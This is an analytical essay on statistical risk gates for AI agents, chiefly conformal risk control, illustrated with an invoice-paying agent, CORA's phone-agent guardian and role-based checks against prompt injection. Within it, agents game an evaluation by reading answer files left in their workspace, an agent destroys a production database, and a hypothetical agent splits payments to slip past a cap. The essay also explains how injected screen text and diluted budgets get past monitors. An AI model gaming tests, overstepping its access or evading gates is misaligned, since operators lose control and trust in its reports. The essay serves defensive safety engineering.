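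The car safety standard ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing in a car is faulty, for example when low sun dazzles a camera that is working as designed. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers can fix or avoid the known hazardous scenarios one by one. For the unknown ones, they have to look for new scenarios and provide evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low. Because that is a claim about a rate, they can support it without listing every hazardous scenario.

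The European Union's AI Act puts more weight on foresight. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers must also evaluate other risks, but only after monitoring reveals them once the system is on the market. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date these duties would start for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it by up to 16 months. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

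### Listing the safe actions instead

A designer can instead list safe actions and have the gate deny everything else by default, so an unforeseen action fails because nobody approved it. This works very well for some agents. If an agent only needs to look up stock levels, the company can give it that one lookup tool, and it can't send money, whatever mistakes it makes.

But if A is the set of allowed calls and circumstances, the remaining risk is E[ L × 1{(c, s) in A} ], which is zero only if everything in A is harmless or never happens. Instead of listing every harm, the designer now has to list actions that are safe whenever the gate allows them, and few useful actions with consequences qualify. The invoice agent needs permission to call `pay`, but the same call can settle one debt or pay another twice.

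The designer can attach conditions to such an action, as Ravindran and Deochake do with network access. Those conditions must then be complete, which is the same problem McCarthy illustrated with the rowboat.

An allowlist reduces the damage an agent can do, often greatly, but some of the permitted actions can still do harm. If PocketOS's key had allowed only adding and removing domains, which is what PocketOS wanted it for, the database would have survived. But the agent could still have tried to fix its problem by removing the domain that customers used to reach the live site.

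An allowlist can also block legitimate work, which is why the invoice company rejected one for bank accounts. Every legitimate account missing from the list stops or delays a valid payment, and pressure from colleagues will tend to make the list longer.

### Adding rules after each failure

A second reply is that the list can grow. Shi and colleagues automated this in their Organizational Control Layer. When an executed action is labelled a violation, an LLM drafts a new rule, and the system tests it on three hostile and three harmless simulated buyers. The system adopts the rule only if the rule catches at least one violation, no violations remain in the trial, and no more acceptable steps are blocked than before.

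Three of the 26 families of candidate rules passed, and all three concerned privacy. The table shows how often violations still occurred with hostile buyers, and how often the system wrongly blocked steps with harmless ones. The experiments used new buyers and kept the rules fixed.

| Rules in force | Violations, Qwen | Violations, Claude | Wrongful blocks, Qwen | Wrongful blocks, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
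| Hard rules only | 57.0% | 52.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Hard rules and the three that passed | 31.1% | 25.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hard rules and one from each of the 26 families | 28.9% | 30.6% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Three learned rules were enough to roughly halve the violations. With Claude, most of the reduction came in privacy attacks, the kind the rules addressed, where violations fell from 11 of 12 negotiations to 3. Attempts to make the seller abandon its role led to 1 violation in 12 both before and after. Violations fell from 7 to 5 with buyers who tried to waste the seller's time, but the new rules had not intervened in those negotiations, so the drop was probably chance. Adding all 26 rules made little further difference to violations and blocked harmless customers. An LLM decided what counted as a violation, and Shi and colleagues found it inconsistent in at least one case.

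Adding a rule works best against a failure that repeats. In a simulated shop, Shi and colleagues added a rule against reordering a product from the same supplier while the earlier order was still on its way. The agent placed a duplicate order in all 12 risky cases without the rule and in none with it. All 12 normal orders went through with the rule in place. As written, the rule would also block a second order that the shop wanted.

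In these experiments, each kind of failure has to happen once before the system can learn from it. That may be tolerable for a duplicate order but not for a deleted database. How quickly the risk falls depends on how many kinds of failure there are. Suppose the invoice company starts with a 1% chance of getting each payment wrong, and after each new kind of mistake it adds a rule that always prevents that kind. If there are ten kinds, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the company will almost certainly have met and banned them all after 10,000 payments. If there are 1,000 kinds, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, it will have met and banned only about 95 of them by then, and the risk will still be about 0.9%.

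A system can also try to anticipate failures. According to Shi and colleagues, AGrail (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) generates safety checks adaptively and keeps the refined versions in memory. This may spare the operator some of the losses that would otherwise occur before a check was written, but the checks still cover only dangers that the model or a person has anticipated.

Railway followed the same pattern after the PocketOS incident, extending the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. Abdelwahab writes that the issue can't happen again, which seems right for deleted volumes. But an agent with the database's password could still empty every table without deleting the volume, and the delay wouldn't apply.

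### Checking effects instead of causes

Some fixed rules catch failures whose cause nobody foresaw, because they check for an effect that many causes share. Wahi found an example by accident. In a set of 47 contract tests, one faulty answer key required the agent to report a full stop as a fatal violation, which no honest analysis would do. Some agents still scored 47 out of 47, which revealed that they had been reading the answers from files left in their workspace. With those files removed, the same agent skill scored 68.1%.

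Wahi now plants impossible cases and treats a perfect score as a warning that the agent obtained the answers. This check works however the agent obtained them, unless the agent deliberately gets the impossible cases wrong.

The invoice company could similarly compare its payments with its suppliers' statements each month, which would reveal any duplicate, whatever had caused it. But this check comes after the payment, so it helps only if the supplier returns the money. Railway's 48-hour delay is better in this respect because it keeps the action reversible until somebody has had time to notice.

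Measuring results also caught failures that Wahi's other checks had missed. Over about fifty rounds of automatic rewriting, the system recorded 13 rejections or reversals. In six of them, the rewrite had passed both the fixed checks and an LLM reviewer, and the problem appeared only when performance fell in use. One of these six rewrites cut a test suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

### Judgments that no fixed check can make

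Wahi strongly advocates fixed checks and lets them overrule any LLM's opinion, so the exceptions Wahi admits carry more weight. Wahi writes, "Mechanical rules catch what they were written to catch", and three of the eleven ways in which evaluation failed have no deterministic answer. These three include misjudging which problem is more serious and whether two explanations mean the same thing.

In one example, a contract clause contained both an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal and a stray semicolon. The agent reported the illegal term, but an LLM judge failed it for not reporting the semicolon. In another, an agent and a human reviewer gave valid but differently worded reasons for objecting to the same clause, and the judge failed the agent for leaving out a standard phrase.

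Wahi's evidence comes from one group of systems built on a single family of models, and the list records problems met along the way rather than through a systematic search. LLM judges also made these mistakes, so the mistakes don't support replacing fixed checks with an LLM's verdict. They do show that code can't settle some questions by comparing strings and numbers, such as whether Monday's invoice and Thursday's reminder refer to the same debt. A clerk who read both would see that they do, but a fixed check can compare only their numbers, dates and amounts.

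## How does conformal risk control turn a score into a guarantee?

A company can use clerks' verdicts on a few hundred past proposals to decide how low a risk score must be before the agent may pay on its own. Conformal risk control (CRC) picks the loosest threshold at which the average harm across the past cases and one imaginary harmful case stays within the risk budget. The expected harm from the next case is then within the budget too, provided that past and future cases are exchangeable.

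### Conformal prediction

CRC grew out of conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s. Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of a single one, and the set contains the right answer at a rate the user chooses, such as 90%.

The common version needs a score for how badly an answer fits a case and a calibration set of past cases with known answers. With 99 past cases, for example, the user computes the right answer's score in each case, sorts the scores and takes the 90th lowest as the cut-off. For a new case, the prediction set contains every answer that scores no higher than the cut-off.

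This works because the new case is statistically no different from the other 99, so the score of its right answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. At 90 of those ranks, the score is no higher than the cut-off, so the set has a 90% chance of containing the right answer.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that such a guarantee holds for any model, data distribution and calibration set size. The proof requires only that the cases be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are invoices drawn at random from a box without replacement, even though each draw affects the next.

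### KnowNo, a robot that asks for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a planner that uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask a person for help. An LLM writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds a fifth option, E, meaning "an option not listed here". The LLM then gives each letter a probability, and the options above a calibrated cut-off form the prediction set. If the set contains exactly one option, KnowNo acts on it. Otherwise, it asks a person.

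In one example, a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. The LLM gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.44 and the metal bowl 0.41. Both are above the cut-off of 0.21, so the robot asks which one the person means.

Ren and colleagues set the cut-off using 400 scenarios for which they knew the right option. If people answer the robot's questions correctly, the robot picks a wrong step only when the right option is missing from the set. A guarantee on how often the sets contain the right option is therefore also a guarantee on how often the robot's plans are correct.

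Option E extends this guarantee to steps the LLM didn't think of. When none of the four listed steps is right, E is the right answer, and the set has to contain it as reliably as any other right answer. The person then tells the robot what to do. So KnowNo doesn't need a complete list of actions, which no one could write for an open world, but it does need a person who knows the right step when the list lacks it.

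In a real office kitchen, the robot chose a correct plan in 87% of trials, against a target of 85%, and asked for help in 67%. It completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of plan, and holds only if the robot has identified the objects correctly and can carry out its chosen step.

### From sets of answers to losses

A set of options is useful when a robot can ask a person to choose from a short list. The invoice gate instead receives one proposed payment and has to decide whether to execute it. Some of its mistakes can also be larger than others, and a guarantee about how often the right answer is missed doesn't account for that.

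Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to any loss that has an upper limit and can only move in one direction as the user turns a dial. For the gate, the dial is the threshold t. As before, L is the loss a payment would cause and S is its risk score. The loss from payment number i at threshold t is

Lᵢ(t) = Lᵢ × 1{Sᵢ ≤ t},

which is zero if the gate holds the payment back. Raising t lets more payments through, so this loss can stay the same or grow, but never shrink. With n past cases and losses between 0 and 1, the rule is to choose the largest t for which

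(L₁(t) + L₂(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

If no threshold satisfies this, the gate always abstains. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies this form of the rule to an agent that operates a phone, treating each proposed tap or swipe as a case.

### Choosing a threshold for the invoices

Suppose clerks check 499 past proposals and find that 15 were wrong, which is a base risk of 3%. The company has meanwhile raised its budget from 1% to 2%. The rule then requires

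(wrong payments at or below the threshold + 1) / 500 ≤ 2%,

so at most nine wrong payments may fall at or below the threshold. (With the old budget of 1%, the limit would have been four.)

The risk scores run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The 15 wrong payments scored 0.04, 0.09, 0.13, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.31, 0.34, 0.41, 0.47, 0.52, 0.60, 0.71, 0.83 and 0.94. The table shows the calculation at several thresholds.

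| Threshold | Past payments it would let through | Wrong ones among them | (Wrong + 1) / 500 | Within 2%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 286 | 2 | 0.6% | Yes |
| 0.26 | 372 | 5 | 1.2% | Yes |
| 0.41 | 433 | 9 | 2.0% | Yes |
| 0.46 | 446 | 9 | 2.0% | Yes, and the largest |
| 0.47 | 448 | 10 | 2.2% | No |
| 1.00 | 499 | 15 | 3.2% | No |

The company sets the threshold at 0.46, just below the score of the tenth wrong payment. On the past cases, the gate would have held back 53 payments, six of them wrong.

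If the company instead measured loss as a share of the $5,000 cap, the fractions lost on payments scoring at or below the threshold could total at most nine. The guarantee would then limit the expected loss per proposed payment to 2% of $5,000, or $100.

The company has to finalize the scoring method before it looks at these 499 cases. If it adjusted the method until the wrong payments among them scored high, the scores would separate right from wrong payments better on these cases than on future invoices, and past and future cases would no longer be exchangeable.

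### Why the rule adds one

The 1 in the formula stands for the next payment. Nobody knows its loss yet, so the rule counts it as 1, the worst possible loss.

Without this correction, the guarantee can fail. Suppose the company had a risk budget of 1% and had checked only 20 payments, all of them correct. The average loss would be zero at every threshold, so a rule based on the plain average would let every payment through. But if 3% of payments are wrong, a random sample of 20 contains no errors 54% of the time. In those cases, the company would execute every payment and face a 3% risk. Those cases alone add 0.54 × 3%, or 1.6%, to the expected loss, which exceeds the budget. The CRC rule gives (0 + 1)/21, or 4.8%, so the gate would abstain until the company had checked more payments.

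The extra caution becomes small as the calibration set grows. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that the expected loss is at least α − 2/(n + 1), which is 1.6% here, if the cases are independent, the scores have no ties, and the budget forces the gate to hold something back. For the invoices, with a true base risk of 3%, the expected loss is just under 2%.

### The proof

When losses are 0 or 1, the guarantee follows from counting the next payment together with the 499 past ones, assuming no two scores tie. The threshold is just below the tenth-lowest score among the past wrong payments. If the next payment is wrong and gets through, at most nine past wrong payments have lower scores, so it is among the ten lowest-scoring wrong payments of all 500. Under exchangeability, each of the 500 is equally likely to be the next one. The chance that the next payment is one of those ten is therefore 10/500,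 or 2%, and it is lower if there are fewer than ten wrong payments in total.

The general proof compares two thresholds. Let T be the threshold that the rule picks from the n past cases. Let T* be the threshold the company would pick if it could already see the next case, which is the largest t for which

(L₁(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + Lₙ₊₁(t)) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

1. T is never larger than T*. The next loss is at most 1, so any threshold that satisfies the rule with the added 1 also satisfies the condition for T*.
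2. At T*, the expected loss from the next case is at most α. T* depends on which n + 1 cases there are but not on their order. Given those cases, the next one is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss is their average loss, which the definition of T* keeps at or below α.
3. At T, the next case causes no more loss than at T*, because T is the same or stricter and the loss can only grow as the threshold rises. Its expected loss is therefore also at most α.

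*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the two ideas in this proof. Exchangeability gives the bound at T*. The one-way loss ensures that the company does no worse with T, which it can compute, than with T*, which it can't. For other losses, a method needs another reason why adding one case changes the result very little.

The proof doesn't depend on why a payment was wrong. A duplicate, a misread amount and a payment in the wrong currency each count as 1. The company never has to describe these errors, but clerks must recognise them. If clerks pass a duplicate as correct, it enters the calculation as 0, so the guarantee covers only the kinds of harm that clerks notice.

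### What a poor score changes

The proof doesn't require a good score, either. If the company replaced the score with random numbers, the rule would again set the threshold just below the tenth of the 15 wrong payments, which would lie on average 10/16 of the way up the scale. The gate would let through about 312 of the 499 payments and hold back 187, only six of them wrong. The 2% guarantee would still hold, but clerks would have to check more than three times as many payments as with the real score. With a perfect score, the gate would hold back only six payments, all of them wrong.

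Ren and colleagues replaced KnowNo's language model, PaLM-2L, with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E whatever they contained. The share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the robot asked for help in 86% of trials instead of 67%.

For this reason, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* calls the choice of score "the single most important decision" in using the method. Vishwakarma and colleagues trained scores to produce small sets and reduced their size by up to 13% while keeping the guarantee.

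### On average, or with a stated confidence?

CRC limits an expected value taken over both the calibration set and the next payment. But a company has only one calibration set. If its 499 payments happen to include few wrong ones with low scores, the rule will set a threshold that is too loose, and the company will keep using it.

With 499 independent cases and a limit of nine, about 46% of possible calibration sets lead to a threshold whose true rate of harm is above 2%. In about one in ten, the true rate is above 2.8%. Other calibration sets produce stricter thresholds that balance these out, so the average stays within 2%.

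Experiments with CRC show the same spread. In one, Angelopoulos and colleagues limited the share of each gut polyp that software missed in medical images to 10%. They randomly split the images into calibration and test sets 1,000 times. The missed share averaged 9.87%, as the theory predicts, but the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded 10%. Part of the spread came from the limited number of test images.

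Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, offer a stronger guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, the true risk at the chosen threshold is at most α. The user picks δ, and 10% is a typical value. For each threshold, the method computes an upper confidence bound on the true risk. It then chooses the loosest threshold such that the bound is below α at that threshold and at every stricter one.

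For losses of 0 or 1, Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial bound. If the true rate of harm were 2%, the chance of finding five or fewer wrong payments among 499 would be 6.6%, and the chance of six or fewer would be 13%. With δ at 10%, the company may therefore allow five wrong payments at or below the threshold instead of nine, which lowers the threshold from 0.46 to 0.26.

The choice of bound matters a lot when the budget is small. A simpler bound, based on Hoeffding's inequality, adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed average. With these numbers, that is 4.8 percentage points, more than twice the budget, so the gate could never act. Bates and colleagues present this bound only as an illustration.

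KnowNo also uses the stronger guarantee, with δ set at 1%. Ren and colleagues point out that the plain guarantee would strictly require a fresh calibration set for every new task.

### Per proposed payment, or per executed payment?

The formula for the gate averages over all proposals, so a 2% limit allows an average of 20 wrong payments for every 1,000 the agent proposes. If the gate executes only 400 of those 1,000, 20 wrong payments are 5% of the payments made.

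The random score is a more extreme case. It is unrelated to whether a payment is right, so 3% of the payments that pass the gate are wrong, the same share as with no gate. The 2% limit is met only because fewer payments go through.

Feng and colleagues define the loss in *CORA* per proposed action, but say a 1% budget means that no more than 1% of "autonomous actions" are harmful. A reader would naturally take that to mean the actions the agent carries out, but the formula doesn't guarantee that limit for those actions.

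Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, suggest using harm per proposal when an operator has a fixed total budget, because it limits the expected harm from m proposals to α × m, however many the operator executes. They suggest harm per execution when an operator wants to act only in low-risk cases. The invoice company might use harm per proposal to plan its losses for the year, while an auditor who samples the payments it has made would care about harm per execution.

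Harm per execution is harder to control because it can rise or fall as more actions are allowed. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains that when a system may decline to answer, its error rate falls if it lets in another correct answer and rises if it lets in a wrong one. The last step of the CRC proof fails for such a loss, and *Conformal Risk Control* gives an example in which applying the rule anyway brings the expected loss arbitrarily close to its maximum.

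Applying CRC to the executed payments alone doesn't solve this. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) notes that selecting cases disturbs the exchangeability of past and future ones, and restores exchangeability with a selection rule that treats all cases alike. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) explains that the difficulty arises because harm per execution is a ratio whose denominator, the proportion executed, is uncertain. Bai and Jin's method bounds the expected value of this ratio directly.

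*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) presents the most widely applicable approach. For each threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the risk is above α. If the results on the calibration set would be very unlikely under that hypothesis, the threshold is acceptable. The risk doesn't have to consistently rise or fall as the threshold increases, so the method works for harm per execution.

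Testing more thresholds raises the chance of approving an unsafe one by luck, so the method has to correct for this. One way is to divide δ by the number of thresholds and run each test at that smaller level. Another is to fix the order of the tests in advance and stop at the first failure, which keeps the total chance of a false approval at δ without dividing it.

Suppose the company wants at most 2% of executed payments to be wrong, with δ at 10%, and has decided to start at a threshold of 0.10 and go up in steps of 0.01. At 0.10, two of 270 payments were wrong. If the true rate were 2%, the probability of a result at least this good would be 9%, which is below δ, so the threshold passes. So do 0.11 and 0.12. At 0.13, there is a third wrong payment, the probability rises to 16%, and the test stops. Starting near zero would have failed at once, because a handful of correct payments is too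 little evidence that the rate is below 2%.

The same 499 payments and the same figure of 2% thus lead to three quite different gates.

| What the company limits to 2% | Method | Threshold | Past payments it would let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per proposed payment | CRC | 0.46 | 446 |
| Harm per proposed payment, with 90% confidence | Risk-controlling prediction sets | 0.26 | 372 |
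| Harm per executed payment, with 90% confidence | Learn then Test | 0.12 | 286 |

An operator can tell which of these guarantees a method gives from its formula, but not reliably from its name. Kotte and *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) both use the name conformal risk control for a guarantee like the one in the last row of the table, not the first.

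### On average, or in every case?

These guarantees all hold on average over many payments, so any particular payment at the gate may have more than a 2% chance of being wrong.

Harm can therefore be concentrated in one group. Suppose 5% of the payments the agent proposes go to foreign suppliers, and 30% of these are wrong and get past the gate. They add 0.05 × 30%, or 1.5 percentage points, to the overall rate. If the rate for domestic suppliers is 0.5%, the overall rate is just under 2%, so the company stays within its budget despite the 30% rate for foreign suppliers. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* warns that a single threshold for everyone has no mechanism to detect or correct this.

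Ideally, the guarantee would hold for each payment given everything the gate knows about it. Without further assumptions, no method can provide a useful guarantee of this kind. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that when the details of a case can vary continuously, a method that predicts a range for a number with such a guarantee must give ranges of infinite expected length. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) describes this result. The equivalent for a gate would be to refuse every payment.

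This is because an exact combination of supplier, amount, wording and date occurs only once, so no past case matches it. The company can therefore learn about it from the calibration set only if similar invoices tend to have similar outcomes. This assumption is often sensible, but these methods otherwise avoid assumptions about the world.

The company can get separate guarantees for a few broad groups, such as foreign and domestic payments, if it defines the groups beforehand and uses each group's past payments to choose its threshold. But only about 25 of the 499 past payments, or 5%, are foreign. Even if the clerks found nothing wrong with any of them, the rule would give (0 + 1)/26, or 3.8%, which is too high for the agent to pay any foreign supplier on its own.

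## Should the guarantee cover a field, an action or a whole run?

A 1% limit means different things depending on what the company counts. If it counts actions, a long run can still be quite likely to include a harmful action, because small risks add up. If it counts all the fields in all the agent's calls, the few that determine where money goes can be wrong far more than 1% of the time. A guarantee for whole runs prevents this build-up of risk, and separate guarantees for dangerous fields keep harmless fields from hiding their errors.

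### How risk adds up over a run

Suppose the company asks the agent to settle a week's invoices in one run of 50 payments. Each payment has a 1% chance of being wrong and getting past the gate. If these failures are independent, the chance that a run has none is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. The other 39.5% of runs contain at least one wrong payment, even though the gate meets its 1% per-payment limit.

Real errors often share a cause, so they may not be independent. If an agent misreads one supplier's layout, it may get all of that supplier's invoices wrong. If errors cluster as much as possible, all the wrong payments fall in the same 1% of runs. If no run contains more than one wrong payment, 50% of runs are affected. Without knowing how errors cluster, the company can only claim that at most half of its runs (50 × 1%) contain a wrong payment.

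To limit harmful runs to 1%, the company could divide that 1% by the number of payments in a run, a method called the Bonferroni correction. Each payment then has a risk limit of 0.02%. At that limit, the CRC rule needs at least 4,999 checked payments before it lets the agent pay anything.

Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, shows that the smaller figure of 39.5% is a safe upper limit if each step's risk stays within 1% even after all earlier steps have gone well. It is also safe under a strong form of positive dependence called association, but a positive correlation between each pair of steps is not enough. Li constructs two three-step cases in which each step fails half the time and each pair fails together 27% of the time. At least one step fails in 73% of runs in one case and 96% in the other, compared with 87.5% if the steps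 were independent, so data on pairs of steps can't determine the risk of a whole run.

Li also measured how often errors coincide in a two-stage security agent. One stage classifies network traffic, for example as a denial-of-service attack, and the other identifies the variant of the attack. Across six language models, the average correlation between the stages' failures was 0.01 on one dataset and 0.58 on the other.

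Using a different model for each stage did not make errors coincide less on the dataset with the high correlation. In a rerun with slightly different data splits, the correlation was 0.51 whether one model handled both stages or each stage had its own model, apparently because some traffic was hard for every model.

Such clustering helps when every step in a chain must succeed, but hurts when a company relies on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes. In Li's example, two steps each fail 5% of the time, with a correlation of about 0.3. The chance that at least one fails is 8.3%, compared with 9.75% if they were independent, but the chance that both fail rises from 0.25% to 1.67%.

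### A guarantee for each action

CORA, Feng and colleagues' system for phone agents, checks each proposed tap, swipe or text entry before the phone carries it out. Its risk model, the Guardian, takes the user's goal, the current screen, the recent steps and the proposed action, and returns a score from 0 to 1. The score depends on the action because the same screen can show a harmless "Cancel" button and an irreversible "Confirm Transfer" button. The Guardian is a vision-language model trained on 1,588 labelled steps. It always assesses an action against the user's original goal and treats any text on the screen as evidence, not as instructions.

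CRC then sets the threshold from other labelled steps. In an experiment with a 5% budget, the threshold was 0.952. The gate let through 89.95% of 1,075 held-out steps, and 2.42% of all steps were both harmful and executed. At the calibrated threshold, a version of the Guardian that scored the screen without seeing the action did almost as well, with 90.23% of steps executed and 2.70% both harmful and executed.

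Refused actions go to a second model, the Diagnostician, which explains the risk and chooses whether to abort the task, ask the user to confirm, or have the agent reconsider. In one example, the agent is about to press a one-tap purchase button, and CORA asks the user first. In another, the user asks the agent to make a document of passwords editable by anyone with the link, and CORA aborts the task.

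CRC assumes that a refused action causes no harm, so the Diagnostician can undermine the guarantee by letting one go ahead. When Feng and colleagues included the Diagnostician's decisions in another experiment at the same threshold, the share of steps executed rose from 89.95% to 93.30%, apparently because the Diagnostician let some refused actions go ahead. Harm rose from 2.42% to 5.67%, over the 5% budget. If both experiments used the same steps, as they seem to have, nearly all the extra actions were harmful.

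A company could avoid this by calibrating the gate and the second model together, so that the loss counts every harmful action that finally runs. CRC would still apply if the second model's verdict on each action didn't depend on the threshold, because raising the threshold could then only add to the actions that run.

### CORA's results on harmful tasks

Feng and colleagues tested CORA on their own benchmark, Phone-Harm. Its 150 harmful tasks cover 29 apps and fall into three equal groups: the user asks for something harmful, text on the screen is meant to redirect the agent, or the agent is prone to a damaging mistake. The table compares CORA with two simpler safeguards and with AutoGLM, a phone agent, running alone.

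| System | Goal achievement | Harm rate | Harm among executed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM alone | 44.44% | 3.58% | 6.42% |
| AutoGLM with keyword rules | 47.47% | 24.37% | 22.59% |
| AutoGLM with a second model as critic | 46.46% | 4.30% | 7.97% |
| CORA | 79.80% | 4.37% | 5.34% |

CORA scores much higher than AutoGLM alone on goal achievement, with slightly more harm. The paper's appendix defines goal achievement as the share of steps that the system executes, so the higher score doesn't mean that CORA completed more tasks. The definition also doesn't fit the results. AutoGLM alone has no gate, so it would execute all its steps and score 100% under this definition, but its reported score is 44.44%.

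The harm rates don't show that CORA made the agent safer, either. Feng and colleagues don't give the budget for this comparison, but their other experiments used 5%. If this one did too, AutoGLM was already within budget at 3.58% without a gate. They also deliberately chose tasks from outside the calibration data, so the guarantee didn't cover them. The harm rate per executed step was lower with CORA than with AutoGLM alone, but only by about one percentage point.

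More encouragingly, CORA called the Diagnostician in only 0.42% of steps on 150 harmless tasks, compared with 19.23% on the harmful ones, so it rarely interrupts ordinary work. It also completed eight of 20 everyday tasks from another benchmark, AndroidWorld, while AutoGLM alone completed six, though 20 tasks are too few to establish a difference.

The keyword rules blocked a step if the agent's reasoning or action contained a listed term, such as "wire transfer" or "gift card". The harm rate was almost seven times as high with these rules as without them. Feng and colleagues say this is because the rules can't cope with varied screens. That would explain why the rules missed harmful steps, but not why harm increased. The appendix defines the harm rate as the share of all steps that are harmful and executed, so blocking some of those steps can't raise it.

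Harm could rise in a live run if the agent responded to a block by trying something worse. For example, the invoice agent might split a payment that exceeds the cap. But the figures contradict the definitions here too. Harm among executed steps divides the same number of harmful steps by a smaller total, so it can't be lower than the harm rate. Yet it is lower for the keyword rules and for two other agents in the comparison, which used GPT-5 and Gemini 3, so the 24.37% is poor evidence about rule-based gates.

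### A guarantee for each kind of field

Rahman and colleagues argue that even a single action is too coarse a unit, because its fields carry different risks. They give each field a role, such as target (who receives something), credential (what grants access), command (what a computer should run) or content (text such as the body of an email). They count a field as violated if untrusted text has changed its value against the user's wishes.

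Suppose an agent's calls contain 10,000 fields and 12% of them are targets, about the average share in Rahman and colleagues' tests. A 1% budget over all fields lets 100 violated fields through. If all 100 are targets, 8.3% of the 1,200 targets are wrong.

The general result takes one line. Let p be the share of fields that have a given role, V the rate of violations that get through in that role, and α the budget over all fields. The role adds p × V to the overall rate, and no other role can add less than zero, so

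p × V ≤ α, and therefore V ≤ α / p.

V reaches this limit when every violation falls in that one role. This is realistic, because a thief has much more to gain from changing an account number than from changing a reference.

A company could protect targets by tightening the overall budget to 12% of 1%, or 0.12%. Rahman and colleagues prove that a gate can't do better if it is given only the scores and the overall losses. They compare two settings with the same scores and the same number of violations. In one, all the violations are in the text of emails, while in the other they are in a high-risk role such as the recipient. The gate gets the same information either way, so it has to be equally strict in both.

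This dilution comes from averaging over fields. The invoice company avoids it within each payment by giving the whole payment a loss of 1 if any field is wrong. But averaging over actions causes the same problem if the agent has other jobs. If it sends 99 emails for every payment it makes, it could meet a 1% budget per action even if every payment were wrong.

Rahman and colleagues solve the problem by applying CRC to each role separately, with its own threshold and budget. If a field fails its check, the gate replaces the value with a trusted one, such as the account number in the supplier register. If that isn't possible, the gate abstains.

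### What separate budgets achieve, and what they cost

Rahman and colleagues tested their method on recorded runs of six language models, using two benchmarks of planted attacks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. The fairest comparison gave every method the same 1% budget for targets. With a separate threshold for each role, between 0.0% and 0.3% of targets were violated and got through, depending on the model. Four ways of setting a single threshold for all fields each exceeded 1% with at least one model, and the worst result was 21.2%.

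With a threshold for each role, the agents completed only 9.4% to 14.9% of tasks, compared with 23.3% to 43.0% for the single-threshold version with the worst violations. This comparison used a score computed from the attacker's intended text, which a real gate wouldn't have. The table shows averages with a realistic score, based on how closely a field resembles untrusted text.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed if the gate blocks flagged calls | Tasks completed if it restores trusted values |
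|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% |
| Fixed threshold for each argument | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% |
| CRC for each role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% |

The fixed threshold, which imitates the existing system PACT, stopped most attacks and reduced task completion much less, but it had no guarantee. All the completion figures are estimates from replays of old runs, in which the agents could not respond to a refusal.

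In two other tests, the role-based method let through no violations in targets. A single threshold let through violations in 10.5% of targets on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, and in 100% of attacked targets on InjecAgent with GPT-4o mini. But the single thresholds had a budget of 10%, so these comparisons are not like for like. The InjecAgent result is still a clear case of dilution. The gate stopped none of the attacks on targets, yet only 2.9% of all fields were violated and got through, well within the 10% budget.

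Separate budgets also need enough examples of each role. Credentials were so rare that a calibration set contained at most 22 of them, and sometimes none. Even if none of the 22 is violated, the CRC rule gives 1/23, or 4.3%, so it can't certify a 1% budget. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands. The pool was large enough for a 1% guarantee, and they saw no violated credentials get through.

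However, the guarantee applies only to the pool as a whole, so a high violation rate among credentials can still be diluted by the other fields. With GPT-4o, the pool held about 500 fields, including 8 to 22 credentials. A 1% limit on the pool allows about 5 violations, and if all of them were credentials, the violation rate among credentials would be at least 23%. A separate 1% guarantee for credentials, with 95% confidence, would require about 300 of them, but all six models together produced only about 91.

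A guarantee for fields also can't show that the agent should have made the call. In Thursday's duplicate payment, the account belongs to the supplier and the amount matches the reminder, so no field counts as a violation. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover the choice of tool, the order of calls or actions the agent left out.

### A guarantee for the whole run

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, treat a complete run as one case. Each step gets a risk score between 0 and 1, which may come from a failed tool call, a poor search result or an unsupported answer. With T steps, the score for the run is

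S = 1 − (1 − S₁) × (1 − S₂) × … × (1 − S_T).

If a search scores 0.10, a database lookup 0.20 and the final answer 0.05, the run scores 1 − 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 0.32. The run's score is always between the riskiest step's score and the sum of the steps' scores. Fifty steps that each score 0.01 give 0.395, as in the calculation for the 50 payments. But S doesn't have to be a true probability.

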